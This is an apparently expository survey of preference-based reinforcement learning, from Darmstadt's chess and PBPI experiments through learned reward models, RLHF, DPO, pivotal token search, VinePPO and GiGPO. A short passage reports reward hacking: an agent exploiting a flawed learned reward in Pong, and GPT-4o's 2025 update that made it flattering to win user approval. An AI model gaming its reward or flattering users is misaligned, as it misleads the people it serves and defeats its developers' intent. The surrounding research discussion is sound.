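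In a final test, Wirth removed every preference that contradicted the original evaluation function. Both training methods then recovered the original weights, even from a random tenth of the remaining data. He concluded that the annotations contained enough information and that noise was the problem. This revised the explanation in Wirth and Fürnkranz's *On Learning From Game Annotations* (2015), which had attributed the problem to the annotators' focus on interesting positions.

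### What the shortfall shows

The final test showed that the annotated positions were varied enough to determine the engine's weights, so their selection alone did not make learning impossible. But the engine's own function would have produced every preference that remained after the filtering, so the test can't show that human judgements contain the same information.

It also doesn't separate noise from the bias towards interesting positions. Suppose an annotator correctly prefers a position in which White has sacrificed a rook for a winning attack. Cuckoo's evaluation function may score that position lower because White has less material, and Wirth's filter would then remove a correct preference. A strong player would also rarely confuse a position winning for White with one winning for Black, so much of the 17% disagreement on such pairs probably comes from the engine's evaluation function,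 which cannot look ahead.

Gomboc and colleagues had already found evidence for this explanation. They compared 649,698 annotated positions from the *Chess Informant* book series with the scores of another engine, Crafty, at different search depths. When Crafty searched one ply (one move by one player) ahead, it agreed with the annotators on about 63% of the pairs of positions that both had ranked one above the other. At ten plies, it agreed on 88%. Since the annotations stayed the same, a large part of the disagreement at low depth must have come from the engine's shallow search.

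They then used a sample of these annotations to adjust 11 of Crafty's weights. Their method maximized the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, so the size of an error did not matter. With all 11 weights starting at 50, the program scored 2.4% in 400 games against the version with hand-tuned weights. After 300 rounds of tuning, it scored 51%. The values of bishops and knights rose to about 285, close to Crafty's usual 300, so these annotations did contain information about material.

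This result makes it hard to argue that human annotations are too noisy or selective to produce a good evaluation function. However, Gomboc and colleagues had an easier task. They left the rest of Crafty's evaluation unchanged, including the values of pawns, rooks and queens. They also let the engine run a short search before comparing its score with the annotation, after early attempts without a full search failed. The Darmstadt researchers fitted their weights to the features of single positions, so the weights had to account for tactics that a search would have found.

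Gomboc and colleagues found a different bias. Of the positions marked as decisive for White, 99% had Black to move, because annotators usually record an advantage just after the player who has it makes a move. A learning program could wrongly infer that having the next move is a disadvantage. The categories also differed greatly in size. Tuning Crafty's normal weights on a random sample almost quadrupled the weight for king safety, and the program's score fell as low as 34% in one test. Sampling equally from each category avoided this problem.

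Using a weighted sum seems to explain little of the shortfall in the Darmstadt experiments. The original engine played much better with the same kind of function, and the neural network correctly predicted only 2.5 percentage points more of the move preferences than Cuckoo's weights did. The lack of search and the choice of positions to annotate seem to matter at least as much as the annotators' mistakes. Wirth and Fürnkranz proposed combining annotations with self-play, in which a program would also encounter the obvious positions that annotators skip.

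### Later work on chess commentary

Later researchers also tried to learn from written comments. *SentiMATE* (2019) classifies comments as positive or negative and uses the results to learn which moves are good. Its developers labelled 2,090 moves by hand to train the classifier. *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (2023) applies a similar idea to chess textbooks. Both approaches can use comments without symbols, but the program may misinterpret a sentence and learn from the error.

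Other work reverses the task and generates comments. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) combines a language model with a chess engine, and human judges preferred its comments to those of earlier systems. According to *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), research on commentary mostly explains single moves after a player has made them.

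*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) reports that commentary based on changes in an engine's score gives too much weight to shifts of 0.1 to 0.3, which human commentators ignore. Such commentary also misses sacrifices and quiet winning moves that barely change the score.

In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 positions analyzed by the Stockfish engine to train language models to choose chess moves. They also trained the models to predict the position after a move and to name legal moves. With this extra training, one model found Stockfish's preferred move in 22.6% of positions, compared with 20.6% without it. The extra training also helped with generating commentary.

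## Why the field turned to learned reward functions

In their chess experiments, the Darmstadt researchers replaced rankings of moves with a function that scores positions. They later made a similar change for control problems, fitting a numerical reward to comparisons of trajectories and then using reinforcement learning to maximize it.

Many other researchers were already learning numerical scores from preferences. Wirth's 2017 thesis groups methods by what they learn, and its overview table lists two lines of work that learn a policy directly, two that learn a preference model (which predicts the better of two actions in a state) and eleven that learn a utility function, his term for a numerical score fitted to preferences.

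The two lines of research that learn a preference model, PBPI and EPMC, both come from Darmstadt. Of the eleven lines that learn a utility function, five had begun by 2012. Ranking actions was therefore never the usual approach, and its apparent decline consists mainly of its developers moving on while few others took it up. PBPI had several weaknesses that could explain this, but some competing methods shared them.

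### The need for a simulator

To learn about a state directly, PBPI has to start rollouts from it. A program can do this with a simulated pendulum, but with a real one, someone would have to restore the same angle and speed before each rollout.

This requirement kept PBPI out of many applications, but it doesn't explain why utility functions were more popular. According to Wirth's table, six of the eleven utility lines need a known model of the environment, which is at least as demanding. Three others need a policy with a fixed set of parameters, though one of them can use trajectories collected in advance instead. Only two lines, from 2016 and 2017, have none of these requirements. EPMC also reduced the need for a simulator without learning a reward function.

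### Comparisons that expire

PBPI discards its training data after every policy update because its action preferences hold only for the policy that the rollouts followed. Wirth lists this among the reasons for PBPI's inefficiency. The judgements behind those preferences remain valid after the update. A judge who prefers a 6-minute trip by ramp to a 13-minute trip on which the delivery robot waited for a crowd will still prefer it after the robot has learned to take the side passage. But PBPI cannot reuse this judgement, because it records only that the ramp is better than the corridor.

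PBPI also needs a judgement for every new rollout it learns from. Wirth calculated that this takes at least 300 comparisons per iteration when there are three actions. The number of comparisons was easy to overlook in the 2011 and 2012 experiments, where a program made them.

The explanation with the clearest support in the group's own writing is that utility functions can evaluate new trajectories without asking the expert. Wirth names this as an advantage and concludes that preference models take less time to compute but usually require more preferences. Expiring data is a weaker explanation by itself, because EPMC kept its old estimates and updated them gradually.

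### No Bellman equation for rankings

The *Bellman equation* states that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value, on average, of what follows. A program can use it to work backwards from later states to earlier ones, without simulating every trajectory to the end. In symbols,

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[Q^π(s′, π(s′))],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over the possible next states.

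For the robot at the junction, the corridor's value of −5 is −1 for reaching the entrance plus an average of −4 for what follows (2 minutes if the corridor is clear, 6 if the robot has to take the side passage). The ramp's value is −6.

Now suppose the program has only the ranking of its choices in front of a crowd, where taking the side passage is better than waiting 12 minutes. This ranking would stay the same if the side passage took 11 minutes instead of 6, but the corridor's value would fall to −7.5, and the ramp would become the better choice at the junction. The ranking at the crowd is compatible with either ranking at the junction, so no equation can derive the junction ranking from it.

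Action rankings thus lack the necessary information, and no algorithm can make up for that. Preferences between gambles contain more information. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove optimality by working backwards from the last decision without using numerical rewards, but their proof assumes a judge who can compare probability distributions.

Fürnkranz and colleagues had left open which trajectory preferences would support value iteration, a method built on the Bellman equation. Wirth's stated reasons for turning to learned rewards concern credit assignment and the number of preferences. The lack of a Bellman equation for preferences plausibly contributed too, but this is an inference from his view that learned rewards have the advantage of working with value-based methods such as temporal difference learning, which use the equation.

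The quadratic growth in the number of pairwise models was probably a smaller obstacle. Schäfer later removed it while keeping the rest of the policy iteration loop.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The alternative is to assume that the judge's preferences come from a hidden reward. A function r̂(s, a) estimates the reward for each step, and R̂(τ) is the sum of these estimates along a trajectory. The probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is then

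P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(R̂(τ₁)) / (exp(R̂(τ₁)) + exp(R̂(τ₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂(τ₁) − R̂(τ₂)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which uses the same logistic curve as Wirth's last chess experiments. The program adjusts r̂ to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, usually by minimizing the sum of −ln P over all of them. Any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximize r̂.

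Suppose the robot's learned reward is −0.5 for each minute and −4 for each collision, and the designer compares two trips:

| Trip | Time | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the clear corridor | 3 minutes | 1 | −1.5 − 4 = −5.5 |
| Waiting for the crowd to leave | 13 minutes | 0 | −6.5 |

The model gives the fast trip a 73% chance of being preferred. If the designer prefers the slow trip, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Changing the reward for a collision to −6 lowers the fast trip's score to −7.5. The designer's choice now has a probability of 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. A smaller penalty per minute would also explain this choice, so the program needs further comparisons to determine both values.

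The change also affects the choice between the corridor and the ramp, although neither trip used the ramp. The corridor takes 5 minutes on average, with a collision on one trip in ten. Its expected score was −2.5 − 0.4 = −2.9, slightly better than the ramp's −3. With the new penalty, the corridor scores −3.1, so the ramp is better. The designer never had to say how many minutes a collision is worth. Preferring the 13-minute trip without a collision to the 3-minute trip with one was enough to show that it is worth more than 10.

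The program can keep this comparison indefinitely, because it concerns two trips and doesn't depend on the current policy. It can also score as many new trips as it can simulate without further input from the designer.

Fitting a reward function also assigns credit to individual actions. Suppose again that a trip with the ramp and the left passage beats a trip with the lift and the right passage. If the program has no earlier data on these actions, it raises the scores of the ramp and the left passage equally. But if earlier comparisons have put the ramp 3 points ahead of the lift, the model already gives this result a probability of 95%. Each adjustment is proportional to the probability of the opposite result, which has fallen from 50% to 5%, so the left passage gets only about a tenth as much credit as before. The probabilistic version of EPMC would divide the credit equally in either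 case. A reward function can also learn from two trips with no states in common, which EPMC cannot.

All this assumes that the judge's opinion of a trip is a sum of scores for its steps. Wirth warns that breaking a preference into such scores is error-prone when the assumption is false. For example, a customer may forgive one late delivery but cancel the contract after a second. The program can represent this only if the state includes the number of earlier delays.

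### The change of direction at Darmstadt

The group first learned a reward, rather than a score for chess positions, in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016). A position's score reflects everything that may follow under good play, while a reward covers only the current step. If the building replaces its lift with a faster one, the value of standing at the junction changes, but the penalty for a collision does not. Wirth's thesis therefore describes rewards as easier to transfer to new environments.

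Each iteration of the 2016 algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a reward function to all the comparisons so far.
2. Improve the policy for this reward, but limit how far it moves from the old one so that the agent keeps exploring.
3. Run 10 new trajectories.
4. Ask for one comparison, between the best trajectory so far and the new one with the highest predicted score.

The first iteration uses two comparisons because the program has no reward function yet. The trajectories that nobody judges are still useful because they show how the environment responds to actions, and the program can score them with the learned reward.

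The researchers tried two ways of fitting the reward. One is a Bayesian method that mainly counts how many preferences a reward function satisfies, with a small logistic term that favours larger margins. The other is a linear program that maximizes the differences in score and gives violated preferences twice the weight. The linear program took less than 0.1 seconds to solve, compared with 80 to 150 seconds for the Bayesian method, and it performed well on all four test problems.

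On the acrobot, the linear version had a median return of −211.3 after 15 iterations, and therefore 16 comparisons, while EPMC had −385.2 under the same setup. Each step subtracts 1 point, so the medians differ by about 174 steps in swinging the rods up.

Learned rewards may not explain all of this large improvement. The new algorithm represented its policy with a Gaussian process, which generalizes between similar states, whereas EPMC stored a separate value for each state. Wirth acknowledges that this probably accounts for part of the difference. The researchers also averaged over only 10 runs and ensured that every run obtained a usable preference within the first three iterations, because random policies rarely reach the goal. As in the earlier control experiments, a program made the comparisons.

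The thesis develops the method further, using only the logistic curve. It reports that about a dozen comparisons were enough for the acrobot, where EPMC needed hundreds, and that five were usually enough to learn to balance a bicycle. However, an iteration could take 1 to 30 minutes of computing time, while EPMC's updates took a fraction of a second.

Unlike a fixed reward, a learned reward can change with each new comparison, so a policy that seemed to be an improvement may turn out to be worse than an earlier one. Wirth's program therefore re-evaluates all its previous policies after each change and continues from the best. In a small grid world, it went back an average of 2.6 to 4.4 iterations, depending on how much each update could change the policy.

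Wirth attributes the change of direction to his EPMC experiments, which had convinced him that credit assignment was the main obstacle to learning from few preferences. A reward function could solve this more efficiently because it applies each comparison to every state and action. It also separates learning what the judge wants from learning how to achieve it, so researchers can improve either part independently. He expected approximation errors to be the main risk.

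The 2017 survey by Wirth, Akrour, Neumann and Fürnkranz brought together two approaches that had started separately, since Akrour, who had worked on ranking whole policies, was by then working in Darmstadt. The thesis chapter that draws on this survey describes preference models as one of three options and explains what each requires. The thesis concludes that utility-based methods had become the state of the art because they generalize efficiently and can reuse data.

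### Human comparisons on a larger scale

The experiments at Darmstadt used small problems, and most of their reward functions were weighted sums of features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and collected comparisons from people.

Their program shows a person two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long. The person chooses the better one, calls them equally good or says they can't be compared. Meanwhile, the agent keeps practising with the latest version of the learned reward. The program fits this reward with the logistic model, but assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

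| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to training with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but mixed results |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg by a two-legged robot | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
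| Driving level with other cars in the game *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the time |

People took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, so the first two groups of tasks required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time each. Christiano and colleagues included the pendulum, one of the eight robotics tasks, as an example of the difficulty of earlier work. Wirth estimated that 700 comparisons would have been enough for only two iterations of PBPI with three actions.

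The last three tasks are the strongest argument for the method, because no obvious reward function describes a good backflip. However, the researchers themselves made the comparisons for these tasks and judged the results by watching videos. The other human results come from a single run per task, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between runs.

On the robotics tasks, human comparisons were 50% to 100% as efficient as comparisons computed from the true reward. They worked better on one task, where the researchers had asked people to prefer clips of a four-legged robot standing upright. This instruction was more useful than the original reward's bonus for staying upright. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the agent failed to complete the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

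To test whether comparisons discard useful information, the researchers trained one reward function on comparisons and another on the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much that the exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore be the better training signal even when exact numbers are available, which the experiments with PBPI and EPMC had not shown.

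The clips also started in different states, which no algorithm known to Wirth and colleagues could handle. The logistic model avoids part of this problem by scoring only what happens during the clip. A person may prefer a clip because the agent started in a good position, but the program still learned well in these experiments.

Because all the clips were the same length, adding a constant to every reward would not change any predicted preferences. The constant matters if the agent can end an episode, since it will try to prolong the episode if the rewards are positive and end it quickly if they are negative. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for a different reason. The end of an episode can reveal information about the task that should come only from the human judge.

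Christiano and colleagues cite three papers from the Darmstadt group: the 2012 PBPI paper, the preliminary 2013 survey and the 2016 paper on learned rewards. They don't cite EPMC, the work on chess or the original 2011 conference paper. They mention the PBPI paper only as an example of research on learning from preferences instead of rewards. They credit the basic approach to Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and the way they ask for comparisons to a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda that develops the idea further, also cites the 2012 PBPI paper.

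The same logistic model later became a standard way to train language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to create OpenAI's InstructGPT. People ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons for training a reward model. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Human evaluators preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The reward model scored only whole responses, so unlike the reward in the robotics tasks, it did not indicate which steps were good.

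### When a single score is not enough

A learned reward always puts trajectories in a total order. This is convenient because, as Wirth and Fürnkranz pointed out in 2013, partial orders generally leave a set of undominated solutions instead of a single best one. But if a robot's designer cannot decide between a fast trip with a collision and a slow trip without one, the reward function still scores one higher or both the same. Christiano and colleagues left pairs that people called incomparable out of the training data, so the scores for such trips depend on what the network learned from other pairs.

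Drago and colleagues fit a separate score for each objective, which preserves the conflict between objectives but gives up a convex loss function. A single logistic score has a convex loss if the reward is a weighted sum of features. With a deep network, as in the 2017 experiments, convexity is not guaranteed even for a single score, so fitting separate scores has less of a disadvantage.

PBPI can take incomparable trajectories as input, but its label ranker also produces a complete order of the actions in each state. In handling incomparability, the switch to learned rewards therefore lost more of the formal framework than of the algorithm's practical abilities.

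More seriously, a policy can exploit mistakes in the learned reward. Suppose 100 routes are equally good, but each learned score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The route with the highest score will seem about 2.5 points better than it is. The better an algorithm is at finding high scores, the more likely it is to find such errors.

Christiano and colleagues observed this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endlessly repeating rallies. The reward function learned from the early comparisons reflected only part of the goal. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, when they can see and correct the behaviour the current reward encourages.

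PBPI is less exposed to this problem because it compares new rollouts in every round. If a policy finds a strange way to get a high predicted score, the judge sees the result before the next update. Collecting these new judgements took more effort than any other part of PBPI, but it also provided this protection. Learned rewards require far fewer judgements, but someone still has to decide when the old ones are no longer reliable.

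OpenAI ran into this difficulty in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. GPT-4o had learned to produce what earned approval at the expense of what the company wanted. The case is not a direct test of the logistic model, because the ratings applied to single responses instead of pairs and OpenAI had made several changes at once.

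Human errors add to the difficulty, especially the mistakes on similar trajectories that Driss and colleagues studied. The logistic model allows for them by not treating every answer as certain, but it cannot recover a distinction that the judge missed.

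## Rollout comparisons in tree search and language model training

Few researchers adopted PBPI's action rankings, but learning by comparing rollouts from the same state is common today. The Darmstadt group applied this method to tree search in 2018. Other researchers later trained language models in a similar way, using partly written solutions as the states.

### Comparisons inside a search tree

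*Monte Carlo tree search* uses simulations to choose a move in the current state. It builds a tree with a node for each state it has explored and a branch for each action. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Follow the branches from the current state until reaching a state with untried actions.
2. Try one of these actions and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. Run a rollout from the new state.
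4. Use the reward to update the average of every action along the path.

In the first step, the program prefers actions with a high average reward, but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced the average rewards with counts of wins. Each node records how often action i has beaten action j, written wᵢⱼ. From these counts, the program calculates an optimistic estimate of how often i beats j:

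uᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ/(wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ) + √(α·ln t/(wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)),

where t is the number of comparisons so far and α controls exploration. The program picks an action that might still be the best, meaning that its estimates against all the others are at least 0.5. It then picks the action with the highest estimate against that one, and compares the two.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the delivery robot has compared only the corridor and the ramp. If the corridor has won 6 of 10 comparisons, the ramp's estimate is 0.4 + 0.34 = 0.74, so the ramp might still be better. If the corridor has won 600 of 1,000, the ramp's estimate is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, and the ramp is no longer a candidate.

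The program also chooses two actions in each of the two states that follow, so the search can split in two at every level. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) criticizes this exponential growth. An ordinary search runs one rollout for a path of n nodes, while the preference-based search can need 2^(n−1), or 512 for a path of ten nodes. The growth slows once one action at a node is clearly best, because the program can then choose that action twice and run only one rollout.

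After each comparison, only the better result moves up the tree. This suits a puzzle, where the player can choose the better continuation, but it can favour actions that the program has already explored. If every rollout has a 50% chance of success, the best of four succeeds 94% of the time, so an action with four rollouts below it looks much better than an equally good action with one.

Joppen and colleagues tested the method on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid to put them in order. They compared it with a tree search that used numerical rewards. Both methods cut rollouts short and estimated the remaining moves from the tiles' distances to their goals, adding two moves for each pair of tiles that blocked each other. The numerical search used the estimate itself, while the preference-based search used only which of two results was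 better.

The researchers tried 40 combinations of rollout length and exploration setting at each of ten budgets, from 100 to 5 million simulated moves per decision. They ran each combination 100 times and counted a game as lost if the program hadn't solved the puzzle within 100 moves.

| Settings | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 40 | Up to 1,000 simulated moves | Both lost most games; numerical search somewhat better |
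| Best of 40 | Above 1,000 | Preference-based search usually slightly better |
| 80th percentile | Around 200,000 | Numerical search far below its best; preference-based search close to its best |
| Untuned | Largest budgets | Numerical search improved faster |

The slight advantage with the best settings is weak evidence. With 100 runs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and picking the best of 40 combinations favours lucky results. The method's tolerance of poor settings is more interesting. Joppen and colleagues suggest that the numerical search often got stuck in local optima because of errors in the heuristic. Comparisons use only the order of the estimates, so a large error has no more effect than a small one if the winner is the same.

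Like PBPI, this method compares rollouts from the same state and chooses from a fixed set of actions. But it stores separate counts for each state instead of training a label ranker, so it can't generalize to states it hasn't visited. A program again made all the comparisons.

### Text as a resettable simulator

When a language model solves a problem, the state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far. An action adds the next *token* (a word or part of a word) or a longer reasoning step. To return to an earlier state, a program only has to give the model the same text again. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO* that most reinforcement learning environments don't allow such resets. PBPI was limited by its need for a resettable simulator, but text generation meets that need automatically.

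*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that feeding the text back in can give slightly different results from resuming the model's original computation. It recommends measuring how much identical replays differ. Restoring the text also doesn't undo changes outside it, such as an order the model has just placed on a website.

PBPI's label ranker would be impractical for language models because there are too many actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need about 5 billion pairwise models to choose one token, and there are far more possible reasoning steps. A language model already gives every continuation a probability, so researchers use comparisons to adjust these probabilities instead.

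### Direct preference optimization

A common way to do this is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. Like the training of InstructGPT, it aims for a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, but it doesn't train a separate reward model. For a prompt x and a response y, the ideal policy π for a reward r has probabilities proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model and β controls how closely the policy stays to it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how to rearrange this equation so that the policy itself defines the reward, as β·ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. That term cancels when the logistic preference model compares two responses, so the probability of preferring y⁺ to y⁻ is

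P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = σ(β·ln(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β·ln(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training adjusts π directly to make the observed preferences more probable. This is not action ranking, because the policy still contains a numerical score for each response and the preferred response need not become the most likely one. Suppose β is 1 and training raises the probability of the preferred response from 1% to 2% while lowering that of the other from 50% to 25%. The formula then gives the preference a probability of 80%, but the model still produces the rejected response more than 12 times as often. A label ranker that had learned this preference would put the preferred action first.

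DPO can even make both responses less likely, if the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that this is a particular problem in mathematics, where correct and incorrect solutions often share many steps. *From r to Q* (2024) interprets the policy's score for each token as the token's *advantage*, which is how much better that token is than the average choice. DPO can therefore learn some credit assignment even from comparisons of whole responses.

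### From rollouts to pairs of next steps

Training a language model on pairs of next steps can give it more direct information about individual decisions. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, using a tree whose branches were reasoning steps. They estimated each step's value from the correctness of the final answers and the model's own assessment of its reasoning. At each depth, they paired the highest-value step with the lowest-value one, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They used the updated model to build new trees.

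The repeated rollouts resemble PBPI's loop, and Xie and colleagues justify them similarly, proving in a simplified setting that training can fail if the comparisons come from a policy too different from the current one. PBPI discards uncertain comparisons, but their method keeps them and gives them less weight. If the search visited the preferred step 30 times and the other step 10 times, their method treats the preference as 75% certain.

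Comparing steps raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of difficult science questions from 60.6% to 76.4%, while comparing whole answers raised it to 75.3%. On competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 32.2% with step comparisons and to 32.9% with whole-answer comparisons. Step comparisons reached 34.7% when the search also had access to correct solutions. Comparing steps is therefore not always better, and the reliability of the labels can matter more than how detailed they are.

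Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes *pivotal token search*, which comes closer to PBPI's comparison of two actions. It looks for single tokens that greatly change the chance of a correct answer:

1. Take a question with a known answer and a response to it.
2. Have the model complete the response many times from different points, and check how often it gets the right answer.
3. If the success rate changes substantially over a passage, split the passage and repeat, until the large changes are narrowed down to single tokens.
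4. Return to the text just before such a token. Pair a token that raises the success rate with one that lowers it, and train the model on this choice with DPO.

Many of the rejected tokens are not mistakes. In one example, the model was solving an equation with fractions. It could validly cross-multiply or multiply by each denominator separately, but it was more likely to reach the right answer after cross-multiplying. The preference for cross-multiplying depends on what the model does next, just as the preference for the ramp over the corridor depended on the robot's habit of waiting for crowds.

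The developers isolate these tokens because a correct response can contain harmful choices. In another example, a solution they could have used as a preferred response contained a token that sharply reduced the chance of success. The model had given this token a probability of only 12%, so training on the whole solution would have reinforced it strongly.

Pivotal token search finds large differences in success rates, without applying a significance test or ranking a fixed set of actions. DPO then receives only the preferred and rejected tokens, not the rates. Phi-4's training used these pairs in one round instead of repeatedly comparing actions under each new policy.

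Because each answer is either right or wrong, the choice between averages and wins matters less than in PBPI. Suppose one token leads to success with probability p and another with probability q. In independent pairs of rollouts, the first token wins with probability p(1 − q) and loses with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, so the token with the higher average also wins more often, and preferences can't form a cycle.

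The developers trained phi-4 on about 247,000 pairs from pivotal token search, then on about 850,000 pairs of whole responses. They also tested the model after each stage and with the second stage alone:

| Training | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 47.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
| Pivotal tokens | 53.6 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
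| Whole responses | 52.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Both | 56.1 | 80.4 | 75.4 |

Pairs comparing pivotal tokens helped more with mathematics, and pairs comparing whole responses helped more with open-ended requests. However, the two sets of pairs came from different questions, and GPT-4o judged the whole responses. The results show that the two stages complement each other, but not how much of the benefit comes from comparing single tokens.

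Later work compares continuations from a shared starting point for other purposes. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to use a stored skill. The method runs the agent from a given point once with the skill and once without it, then ranks the two continuations by outcome and efficiency. This resembles PBPI with two actions, except that it trains the agent with DPO.

*Think Less, Locally* (2026) aims to shorten a model's reasoning. It takes the shortest continuation from a fixed point in a solution that passes a check, and ranks it above the original continuation. As in the cancer simulation, the comparison avoids an arbitrary exchange rate, here between tokens and correct answers. The designer still has to choose how many tokens a continuation must save to be preferred.

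### Estimating the value of each step

VinePPO also runs rollouts from partly written solutions, but it uses the numerical results directly. It modifies *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that normally trains a second neural network to estimate the value of each state. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced that network with rollouts:

1. The model writes a solution, and the program divides it into reasoning steps.
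2. The model completes the solution nine times from the beginning of each step.
3. The share of correct answers gives the value of the state at that point.
4. The change in value over a step becomes its advantage. PPO makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If three of nine completions are correct before a step and eight of nine are correct after it, the step's advantage is 8/9 − 3/9 = 0.56. If only five are correct after it, the advantage is 0.22. Such a small difference would be inconclusive under PBPI's tests, but VinePPO still uses it. As in Lazaric and colleagues' analysis of direct policy iteration, errors in individual estimates can average out across many states.

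The researchers tested VinePPO on two sets of mathematics problems with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It was more accurate than PPO and several simpler methods in every case. Each iteration took up to five times as long as one of PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one. But on the harder problems, VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger one. Increasing the number of rollouts per state from one to nine also improved accuracy and shortened training overall.

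To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same state and estimated the true value of each with 256 rollouts. For most of the training, PPO's value network identified the best step about one time in five, the rate expected by chance. VinePPO identified it much more often. The researchers say that in value-based reinforcement learning, ranking actions correctly matters more than estimating their values accurately, which was also Cheng and colleagues' argument for PBPI. But VinePPO measures how much each step in an existing solution changes the chance of success and uses the size of that change in training, without ever learning a ranking.

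Running the model many times from every step takes a lot of compute. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) avoids this by using a more efficient sampling method to obtain step-level preferences for DPO. Like PBPI, it regularly collects new preferences as the policy changes.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the computation needed for rollouts by letting several trajectories share the same beginning. With about the same budget, branching raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model on four question-answering datasets from 31.8 to 36.8. The paper also relates this kind of training to step-level DPO when every outcome is a success or a failure.

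### Comparing actions in states that recur

Agents that use websites or other external systems can't always return to an earlier state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem in much the same way as EPMC. Its method, GiGPO, runs eight trajectories from the same starting state, finds later states that occur more than once, and compares the actions the agent took in those states.

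Suppose a shopping agent visits the same page of search results three times over two trajectories. In the first, it opens the wrong item, returns to the results, opens the right item and buys it. In the second, it goes to the next page and never finds the item. With a reward of 10 for success and a discount factor of 0.95, the results are:

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Return minus the average |
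|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 9.5 | +3.5 |
| Open the wrong item | 8.6 | +2.6 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −6.0 |

The ranking is sensible, but opening the wrong item gets a positive score because the agent later corrected its mistake. The example shows that returns can rank actions correctly without fully isolating their effects.

GiGPO adds this step-level score to a score for the whole trajectory from GRPO, which samples several responses or trajectories and reinforces those that do better than the group average. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised the success rate from 77.6% to 90.2% on simulated household tasks and from 66.1% to 75.2% on simulated online shopping. Removing the step-level score made the results clearly worse, so the improvement depended on comparing actions in shared states.

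GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second per iteration, compared with 363 seconds for the rest of the training. GiGPO reuses existing trajectories, so it needs no additional rollouts, like EPMC. Unlike EPMC, it observes the returns of those trajectories.

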